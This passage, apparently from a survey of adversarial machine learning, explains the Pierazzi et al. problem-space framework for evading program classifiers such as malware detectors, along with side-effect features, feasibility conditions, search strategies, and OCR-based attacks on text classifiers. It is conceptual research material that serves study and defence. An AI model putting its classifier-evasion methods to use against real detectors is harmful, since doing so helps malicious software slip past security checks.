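These attacks still cause current recognisers to make mistakes, but they don't show that an attacker with only queries could make a recogniser output a phrase chosen to fool a classifier.

### A framework for program classifiers

One careless change can break a program, so limiting the size of the change does little to ensure that an attack is realistic. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) replace that limit with four constraints in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They use "problem space" for the set of real objects, such as programs, and "feature space" for the set of feature lists.

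- **Available transformations** are the changes the attacker can make. In some settings, they can add parts but not remove any.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered program still does what it should. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the framework relies on a set of tests.
- **Plausibility** means that the object looks ordinary to a person who inspects it.
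- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the attack survives steps such as filtering a picture or removing unused code.

The formal version of the last constraint requires preprocessing to leave the altered object completely unchanged, which is stricter than an attack needs. For example, JPEG compression changes almost every picture, but many perturbations still work afterwards.

Satisfying these constraints usually changes more features than the attacker intended. Let x be the original program, x′ the altered one, and Δ the change in features that the attacker wants. The real result is

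t(x′) = t(x) + Δ + η

where η contains what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose a classifier flags any program that scores above 0, and this one scores 0.8. The attacker wants to add a feature that lowers the score by 1.0, which would bring it to −0.2. But the new part needs supporting parts to work, and their features raise the score by 0.3. The program ends up at 0.1, so the classifier still flags it.

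Side effects can also help the attacker, because they don't follow the gradient in either direction. They can differ between programs even when the attacker adds the same part, so the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance. The attacker has to make the change, extract the features again and check the score.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack can exist only if some permitted change to the features fools the classifier. They also prove that an attack must exist if, in addition, the attacker can produce every permitted feature change with a valid change to the object. The hotel example meets the first condition but not the second, since "worst" would fool the classifier but no permitted picture produces it. The attack still works through "pest", which is possible because the second condition is not necessary.

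A feature-space test is therefore useful as a cautious estimate. If a thorough search finds no permitted feature change that works, a real attack is unlikely to exist. If it finds one, the system may still be safe, because there may be no working program with those features. The estimate is cautious only if the test allows every feature change a real attack could cause, including side effects. *DeepTrust* (2025) uses a benchmark with separate tracks for altered feature lists and altered apps.

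The framework also describes two kinds of search. A gradient-driven search uses the classifier's gradient to choose which features to change, then looks for real changes to the object that approximate those feature changes. A problem-driven search starts with random changes to the object and uses the results to guide later ones. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that gradient descent can't be applied directly when the first stage is neither invertible nor differentiable. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports an encoding of the problem that allows end-to-end gradient descent and accounts for side effects.

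Plausibility is the hardest constraint to measure. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, found that some researchers check only that values are whole numbers within a valid range, while others measure the distance to the nearest training example. One work it covers argues for judging the original object, before feature extraction. That makes sense for two-stage systems, because a person normally inspects the document or program, not the first stage's output. In one of Song and Shmatikov's attacks, Tesseract transcribed the phrase "one of the world's best actors" in a film review as "one too the worst best actors", but a person looking at the image would still read the original phrase.
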